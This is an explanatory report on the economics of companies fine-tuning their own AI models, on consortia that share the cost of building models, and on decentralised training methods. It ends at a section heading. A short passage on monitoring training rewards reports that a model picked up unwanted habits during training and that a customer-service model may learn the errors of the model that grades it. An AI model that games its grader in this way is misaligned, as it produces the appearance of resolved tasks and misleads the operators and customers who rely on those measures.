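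Harvey skipped this stage. Its model Tenet is Kimi K3 plus a low-rank adapter that Harvey trained by reinforcement learning alone. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* reports that training used roughly 150 Nvidia B300 chips over two months, which is about 216,000 GPU-hours. That would cost about $650,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, or $1.3 million at $6, not counting the lawyers' work.

Companies usually run reinforcement learning inside a copy of the product. Composer 2 trained with the same tools it would have in Cursor's editor for searching files, running commands and editing code. Each of Harvey's roughly 1,750 training tasks contained a set of client files, a marking scheme and a short request like one from a law firm partner. Marking schemes for Harvey's tasks of this kind average about 50 pass-or-fail criteria. Another model graded the finished documents.

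One of Harvey's experiments measured the effect of training a model separately from the effect of the software around it. The task was to search up to 80 million tokens of documents for risks in a company that a client might buy. No existing model or coding agent met more than 43.8% of the task's criteria. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, met 46.1% when Harvey put it in a new system that let it hand parts of the search to helper models. After Harvey trained it inside that system, it met 60.1%.

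Training a model inside the product can also reduce running costs. Cursor and Harvey both rewarded their models for finishing tasks with fewer tokens. A customer that pays to use a closed model can ask for brevity in the prompt but usually can't train the model to work efficiently with the customer's own tools.

Companies have to keep monitoring the rewards they use in training. While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed the model writing long chains of reasoning into code comments and sometimes using only the command line instead of its other tools, so it added rewards to correct these habits. Intercom trained a separate model to predict whether an answer had resolved the customer's query and used its predictions as one of the rewards for Fin, so Fin can learn that model's mistakes.

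Finally, the company decides which requests its model should handle. Thomson Reuters sends its model high-volume document analysis, such as reviewing thousands of contracts before a merger. Lorica reports that this work makes up 5–10% of the inference in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, which still uses Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and smaller ones for the rest. Intercom, by contrast, moved nearly all of Fin's English-language chat and email conversations to Apex in March 2026, according to its *Announcing Fin Apex*.

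### What the companies measured

In Intercom's own benchmarks, Fin resolved 73.1% of customers' issues without a person when using Apex 1.0, compared with 71.1% with GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.5 and 69.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Intercom told VentureBeat that Apex costs about a fifth as much to run as a frontier model.

Resolving another two percentage points of conversations would bring Intercom only about $3 million a year. Fin resolves almost 2 million issues a week at $0.99 each, or about $100 million a year, and the average resolution rate of 67% that VentureBeat reports implies that it handles about 3 million conversations a week. Intercom's AI group has about 60 people, who would cost $18 million a year at $300,000 each. The group does much more than train Apex, but the comparison suggests that lower running costs matter more to Intercom than the extra resolutions do. Intercom keeps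 that saving because it did not change its prices.

Intercom also cites a large gaming customer whose resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. Intercom chose this example, and Apex replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0, an older model than those in the benchmark, so any newer model might have produced some of the increase. Reid says most of Fin's improvement since its launch came from the systems around the main model, such as those that find and rank relevant documents.

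Cognition trained SWE-1.7 from Kimi K2.7, a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues published these results:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7 | Gain in points | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1% | 42.3% | 12.2 | 46.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 8.8 | 86.9% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.5% | 77.8% | 4.3 | 84.4% |

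The largest gain is on FrontierCode, which Cognition designed around its own idea of good software engineering. This is expected if a company trains its model for the qualities it tests. Users who share Cognition's priorities benefit, but the smaller gains on the other two benchmarks are probably a better guide for everyone else.

Harvey tests models on its own Legal Agent Benchmark, where a task counts as passed only if the finished work meets every criterion. Tenet passed 19.7% of the 120 held-out tasks (about 24) and the original Kimi K3 passed 10.8% (about 13), according to Fireworks AI, the hosting company that helped train Tenet and sells the same service to others. A task costs $5.92 with Tenet and $5.62 with Kimi K3, which works out to about $30 and $52 per passed task.

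Fireworks AI reports a rise from 58.8% to 74.0% on APEX Agents, another test of legal work. But Harvey found that Kimi K3 scores 67.5% without the extra training when it runs in Harvey's own software. Training therefore accounts for about 6.5 of the 15.2 points, and Harvey's software for the rest.

Harvey achieved its largest cost reduction by training GLM-5.2 for a narrower task, filling in tables of facts from up to 10,000 documents at a time. Compared with the strongest alternatives, the model's answers scored 3.6 points higher and its citations 12.1 points higher, at roughly a tenth of the cost per table cell.

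Bloomberg reported in late September, citing people familiar with the work, that Harvey's gross margin had turned positive after the company released Tenet in August and made other changes to how it uses AI. Tenet probably explains little of the recovery, because Harvey described it in the August announcement as a research preview and listed moving the research into production as a task still ahead. Cheaper rented models and better routing could have had a much larger effect by the time of Bloomberg's report.

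### When a model pays for itself

If the aim is to save money, a company can check the plan with a simple rule. Training pays when

tokens per month × saving per token × months of useful life > programme cost + upkeep

Suppose the programme costs $5 million, the company saves $4 per million tokens and the model stays useful for 12 months. Then

5,000,000 / (4 × 12) ≈ 104,000 million

so the model must process about 104 billion tokens a month before upkeep. If testing, retraining and on-call engineers cost $200,000 a month, it needs another 50 billion.

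| Programme cost | Saving per million tokens | Useful life | Tokens needed per month, before upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $4 | 12 months | 104 billion |
| $5 million | $4 | 6 months | 208 billion |
| $5 million | $1 | 12 months | 417 billion |
| $40 million | $4 | 24 months | 417 billion |
| $40 million | $1 | 24 months | 1.7 trillion |

The programme costs much more than the final training run. Thomson Reuters' final run cost less than $450,000 in computing, but its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, told Lorica that the two-year effort had cost roughly $40 million, including people and infrastructure, or about 90 times as much. Thomson Reuters also started with several trillion tokens of its own content and more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, neither of which a newcomer could quickly buy.

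Some companies spend much less to train their own models. C3 AI credits a small data-science group with the work. Reddit rented equipment through Amazon's Nova Forge service, which supplies partly trained models and manages the training. Reddit reports that its moderation model misses fewer threats and does work that used to take several models.

The company saves money only on the tokens it moves to its own model. At a saving of $4 per million tokens and a useful life of two years, Thomson Reuters' model would have to process 417 billion tokens a month to recover $40 million. If that were 5–10% of CoCounsel's inference, the whole product would have to process 4 to 8 trillion tokens a month. Thomson Reuters may have other reasons for the investment, such as better legal work or control over its data, and it can reuse the infrastructure for later models.

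Harvey is one of the few companies that use tokens on this scale. 凤凰网 reports that it uses 13 trillion a month for more than 100,000 lawyers, or about 130 million per lawyer. That is plausible for agents, since Kimi K3 used an average of 7.5 million tokens per Harvey task in tests by the benchmarking company Vals AI. At that rate, 130 million tokens would cover about 17 tasks a month.

Harvey's accounts also suggest that a saving of $4 per million tokens is too high to assume. Its revenue in August was just over $350 million a year, or $29 million a month. At a gross margin of minus 50%, delivering the service would cost about $44 million a month. Even if all of that went on tokens, Harvey's 13 trillion a month would cost an average of $3.40 per million. At a saving of $1 per million, a $5 million programme would need 417 billion tokens a month to break even over a year, only about 3% of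 Harvey's use.

The saving also shrinks as rented models get cheaper. Suppose a company pays $5 per million tokens for a rented model and $1 to run its own. If the rental price falls threefold over a year and the company's own cost stays the same, its average saving that year is about $2 per million tokens instead of $4. It then needs about 205 billion tokens a month to break even, instead of 104 billion. If the rental price keeps falling at that rate, the saving disappears after about a year and a half.

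The right comparison for a trained model is with the cheapest model that can do the job without further training, not with the most expensive alternative. Training saves money only if it makes a cheap model good enough to replace a more expensive one. If the original Kimi K3 were good enough for a task, Harvey would save nothing by using Tenet, which costs slightly more per task.

### Whether general models catch up

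When Intercom released Apex, the investor Tunguz (2026) warned that such gains may be temporary because general models keep improving. He cited "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on specialist knowledge.

Intercom's own history partly supports him. When Reid's team first built Fin, they fine-tuned models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series and tested them on real customers, but improving the prompts gave better results. A much better frontier model seemed to arrive every quarter or two, so the company chose not to invest in training. Reid told Chain of Thought that this changed in 2025, as frontier models became nearly as intelligent as Fin's core task requires. Once models reach that level, cost and control matter more than extra intelligence.

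Models still have much room to improve at legal work, and general models have improved at it quickly. In May 2026, the best model that Harvey tested on its benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of the tasks. In August, Tenet ranked second with 19.7%. By November 19, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 27.1% and four other general models had scored above 23%, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026).

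The August and November scores are not directly comparable, because in between Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the test and Vals AI changed its testing software. Kimi K3 scored 10.8% on the old version and 12.9% on the new one, which gives a rough idea of the effect. If Tenet's score rose in the same proportion, it would be about 24%, close to the leading general models. With only 120 tasks, the statistical error on such scores is about 4 points, so nobody could say with confidence which model is best. But most of Tenet's August advantage over general models had probably gone within three months.

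Tenet might still be cheaper than some of them. Gemini 4 Argon cost $10.55 per task in Vals AI's test. But Muse Ember scored 25% at a listed cost of 12 cents, or about one cent per million tokens, which is so low that it may be a promotional price or an error.

Specialisation still seems to help when the starting point is equally good. On Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which gives no credit for work that contains a serious invented fact, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 scored 20.8% and the general GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0%. The legal version has a built-in legal search index, which may account for some of the difference. Either way, the result is awkward for Harvey, because OpenAI, its supplier and investor, sells the specialised product that leads Harvey's benchmark.

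A specialised developer can also benefit from general progress by moving to a better base model. Intercom declined to tell VentureBeat which base it used for Apex 1.0, partly because it planned to switch. Apex 2.0 combines a stronger base with new training data, and Fin reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than with Apex 1.0. Another new Intercom model, for multi-step queries, achieved 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5 in the company's tests. C3 AI has repeated its training on five generations of base models.

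The lasting assets are mainly the data, tests and practice environments, which a company can reuse with each new base model. The trained model itself has a short useful life, so a company that retrains every six months should count the cost of each round as upkeep.

Competitors can train their own models too. In March, Intercom's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, told VentureBeat that nobody else in customer service would have a model like Apex "for a year or more". Six months later, its rival Decagon was sending most of its queries to its own models, though they may not be as good as Apex.

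### The hardest tasks and the step to pretraining

Companies with their own models still pay to use frontier models for their most difficult work. Constantin reports that Anthropic showed investors a slide about start-ups that train models and reminded them that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but Cognition's results support the claim, since Opus 4.8 beat Cognition's SWE-1.7 on all three benchmarks. Intercom now uses its own model to answer most conversations, but it remains a heavy customer of Anthropic for other parts of Fin and for its engineers' coding.

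This limits the savings from training but doesn't make it pointless. Suppose a company moves 80% of its tokens to its own model and keeps sending the difficult 20% to a frontier model, which costs five times as much per token as the model the company replaced. The difficult 20% already made up 56% of the original bill, so even if the company's own model were free to run, the bill would fall by only 44%.

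Cursor has tried hardest to close the remaining gap. It released its first Composer model in late 2025. For version 1.5 it increased its reinforcement learning more than 20-fold, and for version 2 it added continued pretraining. When Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX in April 2026, it said that a lack of compute had held back its training. Soon afterwards it began training a model from scratch, without an open-weight base, using 10 to 20 times as much compute as its earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*.

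In July, Cursor released Grok 4.5, a model it had trained jointly with SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, giving Cursor access to what Cursor (2026) calls the world's largest fleet of GPUs. Cheaper training had allowed Cursor to build a good coding model on Kimi while it was independent, but it joined a company with far more computing power to pretrain a model of frontier size.

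The additional compute has not put Cursor clearly ahead. Grok 4.7, trained on a new and larger base, scored 46.3% on Cursor's own test of software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 51.8%, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. Grok did better on electrical engineering and on Harvey's legal tasks, but worse on long tasks at the command line. Grok 4.5 had an advantage on Cursor's test at first because Cursor had accidentally trained it on an old copy of the company's codebase. Cursor disclosed the error and left the test out of its published comparison.

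Cursor also kept its smaller model, Composer 2.5, which it built on Kimi K2.5. Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Grok 4.5 launched at $2 and $6 for the same amounts. Cursor plans to release more models of Composer's size, so its customers can use the cheaper model for routine work and pay for the larger one when a task needs it.

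## Groups that pool resources to build a shared model

Cursor overcame its shortage of computing power by selling itself to SpaceX. An organisation that wants to stay independent can try to split the cost of a model with others. Volunteers, governments and companies have tried this since 2020, and some have produced useful models. Very few have set up anything that its members jointly own and run.

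### One cost, many users

Suppose 20 companies could all use the same model. Training it costs $10 million, roughly the Hugging Face draft's figure for a model trained from scratch. During the one year it stays useful, the model is worth $2 million more to each company than the best free downloadable model. No company would build it alone. If all 20 split the cost, each pays $500,000 and ends up $1.5 million ahead, before the cost of running the model.

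Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from the people who already have them. If the group publishes the weights under a free licence, the model is a public good, because nobody can stop outsiders from using it. If only paying members receive the weights, the model is a club good, because the group can exclude outsiders but one member's use still doesn't limit another's.

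| Companies that join | Each member pays | Each member's net gain | Outsider's gain if the weights are public | Outsider's gain if only members get them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | no outsiders | no outsiders |
| 10 | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million | 0 |
| 6 | $1.67 million | $0.33 million | $2 million | 0 |
| 5 | $2 million | 0 | $2 million | 0 |

If the weights are public, each company does best when the others pay. Once ten have committed, an eleventh would be paying about $900,000 for a model it would get anyway. Members can keep dropping out until six remain. Each one then knows that leaving would probably end the project, because five companies would gain nothing by continuing. But every company would rather be one of the 14 that pay nothing, so all 20 may wait for someone else to start.

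A club prevents free riding by denying the model to companies that don't join, but this exclusion also creates waste. For example, a charity that would gain $100,000 from the model can't afford a $500,000 share, even though giving it a copy would cost the members almost nothing.

A government can also pay for a public good through taxes. A single sponsor may gain so much from the good that it pays the whole cost and lets everyone else benefit, as the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. A group can also publish a basic model and keep a better version for its members.

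Falling training costs make groups easier to form but also less necessary. If the $10 million cost falls threefold a year, two companies can afford the model after one year, and a single company would pay for it alone after two. The weak point in the example is the $2 million each company is willing to pay, because the group's model may be worth nothing extra by the time it is finished if Alibaba or DeepSeek releases a better one for free. A group therefore needs to offer its members something they can't download. It also has to persuade them to pay again when the model becomes outdated.

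### Volunteers on borrowed computers

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. They had skills and spare time but no large computers, so they relied on donated ones. Google supplied the chips for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that members released in 2021. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) dates the growth of open language models from that release.

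Companies soon built on EleutherAI's work, as in the example. In 2023, the American data company Databricks fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI's Pythia family and released the result, Dolly 2.0, for commercial use. Databricks paid for the fine-tuning data and a short training run, and got the pretraining for free.

BigScience was a larger project, a year-long research workshop organised by Hugging Face with more than 1,000 researchers. In July 2022 they released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that covers 46 human languages. The final training run took about 1.1 million GPU-hours on a French public supercomputer, under a grant worth roughly €3 million. Anyone could download the weights, but the licence forbade a list of harmful uses, so BLOOM would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

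Both groups mainly served research, and Lambert lists BLOOM and Pythia among the key open models for research. Both groups could get labour from volunteers but needed someone else to provide the computers. BigScience was also a temporary project with no income to pay for a successor.

### Publicly funded consortia

Apertus is the best-documented public project. Researchers at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages.

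Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, more than six times as many as the main pretraining phase of Olmo 3. The run's 6 million GPU-hours exclude failures and downtime. They think a repeat would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $18 million.

According to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, the supercomputing centre committed more than 10 million GPU-hours to Apertus and to research on more specialised models. The ETH Board, which oversees Switzerland's federal universities, also contributed. At the same price, the computing was worth a little over $2 per Swiss resident. Taxpayers can't decline to pay their share, so nobody in Switzerland benefits without contributing, but people in other countries can.

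The project is distinctive in how it treats data. The team used only openly available text and removed websites whose owners had blocked AI crawlers, even from copies collected before the owner objected. During training, the team left some tokens out of the error calculation, which made it much harder for the model to memorize passages. The team published the weights, the code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts for rebuilding the data.

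For a fully open model, Apertus did well on multilingual tests, and it sometimes matched or beat open-weight models of similar size. It was weaker on other tests, such as recognising implicitly toxic text, where the larger Apertus scored 70% and the smaller one 80%, while seven open-weight models scored between 84% and 87%.

A lack of computing power does not fully explain such gaps. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, half as many as Apertus. It was nine months older but much better at mathematics and programming. Pooling computers gave the Swiss team enough compute to compete, but the team lacked DeepSeek's methods. Apertus's dense design, restrictions on data and lighter post-training probably all contributed to the gap.

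Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that people downloaded Apertus more than four million times in the year after its launch. Downloads are a weak measure of regular use, since one organisation can download the same model many times. Ibrahim also writes that some early users called the model "unusable", and that version 1.5 has narrowed the gap with its rivals but is still weak on important tasks.

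There is better evidence of use in individual products:

- The canton of Ticino has installed a translation tool that runs on Apertus. Its staff handle confidential documents in several languages and want to keep them on the canton's own systems, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*.
- Liip, a Swiss digital agency, ran Apertus and another model in its chatbot product. Liip's *Apertus after 8 months* concludes that "both models get the job done". The agency stresses that this was a practical report and not a scientific study, since users asked different questions over time.
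- The privacy company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo, in September 2026. This makes it available to tens of millions of users, though how many choose it is another matter.

The Proton agreement also gives the researchers user feedback, which money for computers could not buy. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, explains that leading companies improve their models with feedback from millions of users, which academic projects rarely get. Lumo's users can now choose to send anonymous feedback on Apertus's answers, and Proton passes it on to the team. Intercom and Cursor collect this kind of information from their own products every day.

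OpenEuroLLM shows how hard it is to run a consortium across many countries. About 20 European universities, companies and computing centres started it in 2025, with a budget of €37.4 million, to build open models for Europe's languages. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM first year progress and next steps* reports that the project's coordinator, Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, said it had met its first-year goals but still had to secure more compute for the final models. Without that compute, a group can build datasets, tests and software, but it can't promise its members a finished model by a certain date.

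India's BharatGen consortium has much more hardware. Analytics India Magazine reports it has secured 13,640 H100 chips and almost ₹1,000 crore (over $100 million). Using all of those chips, it could complete the 6 million GPU-hours of Apertus's main run in less than three weeks. The consortium began with seven institutes and is adding two more. Its early releases include a text model with 2.9 billion parameters, and it hopes to reach a trillion. BharatGen's Rishi Bal said the team first needs to find the people to build a model of that size.

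### Non-profit laboratories

A non-profit laboratory can avoid slow negotiations between partners because one organisation makes the decisions. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops Olmo, for years depended mainly on the fortune of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million in cash and equipment for open models.

The Allen Institute for AI reported that its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model performed nearly as well as Qwen models of the same size, despite training on far fewer tokens. The whole Olmo 3 project, including experiments, took slightly fewer GPU-hours than Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate it would take to repeat the larger Apertus training run.

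Percy Liang's team at Stanford started Marin, a project that lets outsiders take part in developing models. Anyone can propose an experiment on a public website, and the team publishes the plans and results of its runs, including those that fail. Google has provided much of the computing. Marin's first model, with 8 billion parameters, beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on 14 of 19 benchmarks.

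Researchers seem to use these models more than software companies do, but the models still matter to products because other developers reuse what the laboratories learn. The Swiss team tested its design by partly repeating the training of Olmo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, and found that its own changes made training 30–40% more efficient. It took its multilingual text from FineWeb-2, a collection published by Hugging Face. The team benefited from both organisations' spending without joining a group or signing an agreement.

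This kind of cooperation has no membership and cannot exclude anyone. It also cannot make the people who benefit contribute, so it depends on the institutions that continue to pay.

### Nvidia's coalition

In March 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition, with eight other companies as founding members: Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. Nvidia and the French developer Mistral agreed to build a base model together and train it on Nvidia's cloud service. The other members were to help with later training. For example, Cursor offered test data and information about what programmers need, and the Indian company Sarvam offered its experience with local languages.

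The base model will become the foundation of Nvidia's Nemotron 4 family, which Nvidia has announced but not released. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia described the first model, Nemotron 4 Super, as "coming in early 2027". Larger and cheaper versions, Ultra and Lightning, will follow, according to IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026).

The project may be running later than its staff had hoped. Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) cites an August report in The Information in which employees said Nemotron 4 could be ready by late autumn and expected its largest version to have at least a trillion parameters. Nvidia did not confirm these details.

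Nvidia promises that Super will generate tokens five times faster with "frontier accuracy". The model hasn't been released yet, so outsiders can't check this, and no member can yet have put the finished model into a product.

The coalition avoids the free-rider problem because Nvidia pays for pretraining, the expensive part. Nvidia sells chips for running models, so it can profit even from companies that contribute nothing. Members provide data and expertise, which cost them much less than pretraining would, and in return they can steer the model towards their own needs. This may explain why companies keep joining. IT之家 lists Databricks and the security company CrowdStrike among the partners, and two new ones, ReversingLabs and Veracode.

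The members seem to have little formal power. Nvidia's founding announcement describes what each company may contribute but mentions no votes, fees or shared ownership. Its legal notice says the release and timing of products remain "at the sole discretion of NVIDIA". This is standard wording for a listed company, but it also accurately describes Nvidia's control of the project.

### Project Tapestry

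Project Tapestry aims to give its members more control. The AI Alliance, a non-profit association of more than 200 organisations, launched it in May 2026 at a workshop in Paris. Its chief science adviser is Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. Its chairman, Anthony Annunziata, also works for IBM.

Each member will receive a shared base model and train it further on its own computers. A member that can't let its data leave the building can send back only the changes to the weights. The project then checks these changes and merges the useful ones into the base. Every member can also make its own version of the model, which it fully owns. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes four ways to contribute data:

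- publish it for everyone
- let the group train on it but not pass it on
- keep it on local computers and share only the changes to the weights
- use it only in the member's own version

The project's architect, Christopher Nguyễn, calls its main principle "anti-capture". He wants to make sure nobody can take the model away from its members after a change of strategy. The plans include a record of every contribution, a way to undo any of them, and reviewers like those in open-source projects.

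AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports that BharatGen, Australia's Monash University and two other sites, in Sydney and Virginia, trained shared models without moving any training data. The first results appeared on September 1. When the sites merged their weights half as often, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site had more GPUs and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished early and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. This is a problem for any group of unequal partners, because the strongest member gets the least from the others and has the least reason to stay.

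The project also tried to adapt models to local cultures by training them further on local text. This changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. The AI Alliance published this failure along with the successes, which makes its account more credible than most such announcements.

Tapestry is still far from its goal of building the best model. It plans to build a small base model by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale one no earlier than summer 2027, if it can find enough money, data and computers. Until it can afford its own base model, it may build on somebody else's, according to its technical website.

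The project promises contributors the right to make their own versions, but it also says that the shared model will be open. If the licence is permissive, companies that contributed nothing can do the same. Contributors would then gain mainly from having their data in the model and a say in its development. That could be enough for a government that wants a model to work in its language, but a software company may prefer to wait and download the finished model.

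### Groups that keep their data to themselves

Some groups have data that nobody else can get, so they don't have to worry that a general developer will release something better for free. Mozilla describes Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud, and in ten days they recorded about 300 hours of speech. The broadcaster later reported that its system transcribed the language with 92% accuracy.

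The licence on the recordings keeps them under the control of the communities that gave them, so a company can't simply take them to improve its own product. Te Hiku uses its models in tools for transcription and pronunciation. The models are much smaller than a frontier language model, so the project could start without an enormous computing budget. It later received about NZ$13 million from the government for a wider language programme.

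Drug companies have a different reason to keep data private. Each has spent years measuring how possible drugs attach to proteins and would not give those results to a competitor. OpenFold3, an open model that predicts the shapes of these molecules, was trained mostly on public data. AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex agreed to train it further on their private results.

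Apheris, which provides the software, describes a training project in which five drug companies each prepared their own dataset to a common specification and kept it on their own systems. Only the training results moved between them. Getting approval from each company's security staff took a lot of work, even though the companies did not have to redesign their systems to use the software. Apheris sells this service, so independent tests would be better evidence of how much the shared model improved.

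The original OpenFold3 is a public good that everyone can use, including commercially, while the improved version is a club good for the companies that contribute private data. A competitor that stays out misses the part that cost the most to create. Software companies could do the same with a shared model for detecting fraud, for example, but they would first have to agree that the benefit was worth helping their rivals.

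### Who owns and votes

The International Cooperative Alliance, which represents cooperatives worldwide, defines a cooperative as an association that its members jointly own and democratically control. In a basic cooperative, every member has one vote, however much it has paid in. None of the larger groups clearly meets this standard.

| Group | Who pays | Who decides | Who can use the weights | Known products |
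|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | French public computing, volunteers' time | Volunteers, with Hugging Face as organiser | Anyone, except for banned uses | Mostly research |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | The two universities and the computing centre | Anyone | Lumo, Ticino's translator, Liip's chatbots |
| OpenEuroLLM | The EU and the partners | The partners | Anyone, once the models are ready | Final models still to come after year one |
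| Allen Institute for AI | Donors, the US government, Nvidia | The institute | Anyone | Mostly research |
| Marin | Google's chips, donors | The core team, after public proposals | Anyone | Mostly research |
| Nemotron Coalition | Nvidia, plus members' data | Nvidia, with Mistral on the base model | Anyone, once Nvidia releases them | None yet |
| Project Tapestry | Members' own computers, sponsors | The AI Alliance, until it agrees on permanent rules | Members own their versions; the base is to be open | None yet |
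| Te Hiku Media | Its own work, public grants | A broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes | Those the community allows | Transcription and pronunciation tools |
| Drug companies | The companies | The companies, by contract | The companies | Their own research |

Te Hiku is the closest to a cooperative in its ownership, because it belongs collectively to the five tribes of its region. The drug companies also share control, but through contracts between businesses. Tapestry might become a cooperative if its permanent rules give members binding votes, but so far AI Alliance has said only that contributors will help shape its governance. The Nemotron Coalition is one sponsor's project with partners. The non-profit laboratories are too, in a looser sense, since they answer to their boards and donors.

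A company that only wants a base model may not mind if the sponsor loses interest, because it can keep using any version released under a licence such as Apache 2.0, which Apertus uses. But the licence doesn't guarantee a next version, and models go out of date quickly, so the right to keep an old one soon loses value. If Nvidia stopped work on Nemotron, its partners would have the published weights and their own data, but they would need a new sponsor to pay for pretraining.

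Voting rights would not solve that problem unless the members also had money. A cooperative of 20 companies could decide to train a successor, but it would face the same bill, and its members would be just as tempted to let others pay. It would also have to make technical decisions quickly while its members disagreed about which languages, skills and products mattered most. Antoine Bosselut, one of Apertus's leaders, told the Tapestry workshop that a coalition needs a clear purpose beyond producing another model. He said it also needs data and tests that will last for the second and third versions.

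The group also has to turn the model's weights into something people can use. In Mozilla's survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap to poor tools rather than the models' abilities. Tapestry has set up a working group for this problem, and the Swiss team found partners, such as Proton, that already had products and users.

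## Training one model on computers in many places

A group without a sponsor's supercomputer could try to combine the computers its members already have. Project Tapestry's sites do this by exchanging changes to a shared model's weights, and several companies have tried it with strangers' machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large company spreading one training run over several of its own data centres and a community training a model over the ordinary internet with nobody in central control. The community version could spare a group the cost of a data centre, but it is much harder because the connections are slow and people can switch off their machines at any time.

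### Why developers keep the chips together

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train it on different text. After every step, they average their updates so that all the copies stay identical. In a large cluster, this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

Suppose the model has 10 billion parameters and each update uses 2 bytes per parameter. One full update is then 20 gigabytes. The servers in a data centre exchange tens of gigabytes a second, so this takes a second or less. Over an internet connection of 1 gigabit a second, it takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the chips wait for every exchange, then

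share of time spent computing = 10 × steps between exchanges / (10 × steps between exchanges + 160)

| Steps between exchanges | Computing time | Waiting time | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 160 seconds | 6% |
| 100 | 1,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 86% |
| 500 | 5,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 97% |

With 500 steps between exchanges, waiting adds only about 3% to training time. Home connections are much slower than 1 gigabit a second, especially for uploads. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second and calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over such connections would take 5,000 years.

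### DiLoCo

The difficulty with exchanging updates rarely is that the copies drift apart. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, deals with this by training at two levels:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model, with weights θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for several hundred steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights, θᵢ, from the weights it started with.
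4. The sites average these differences. For k sites, average change = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ).
5. A second optimiser treats the average as one large update and applies it to the shared model. It uses momentum, so it also keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds.
6. Every site receives the new shared model, and the cycle starts again.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *DiLoCo* with eight sites and a model of 150 million parameters. They measured prediction error as perplexity, where lower is better. Exchanging updates every 500 steps gave a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and an exchange at every step. The method also worked well when each site had a different kind of text, which would suit a group whose members hold different data.

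The researchers got a better model than DiLoCo's by spending the same compute on eight times as many steps in a row. Perplexity fell to 14.72, though training took eight times as long. Extra sites also helped less and less. With a different kind of text at each site, perplexity was 14.91 with 16 sites and slightly worse, at 14.96, with 64 sites, which used four times as much compute. Epoch AI uses results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and that if the trend continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

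The original method also makes every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes this requirement by having a central program merge updates as soon as a minimum number of sites have sent theirs. A site that fails catches up later. In simulations with 2.4 million chips, 86% of the system's time was productive when the chips were divided into 16 independent groups, compared with 40% for a single group.

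These methods also suit companies that have run out of power or space at one location. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96% of the speed of a single site. Even so, in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres before they spread training across sites.

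### Sending smaller updates

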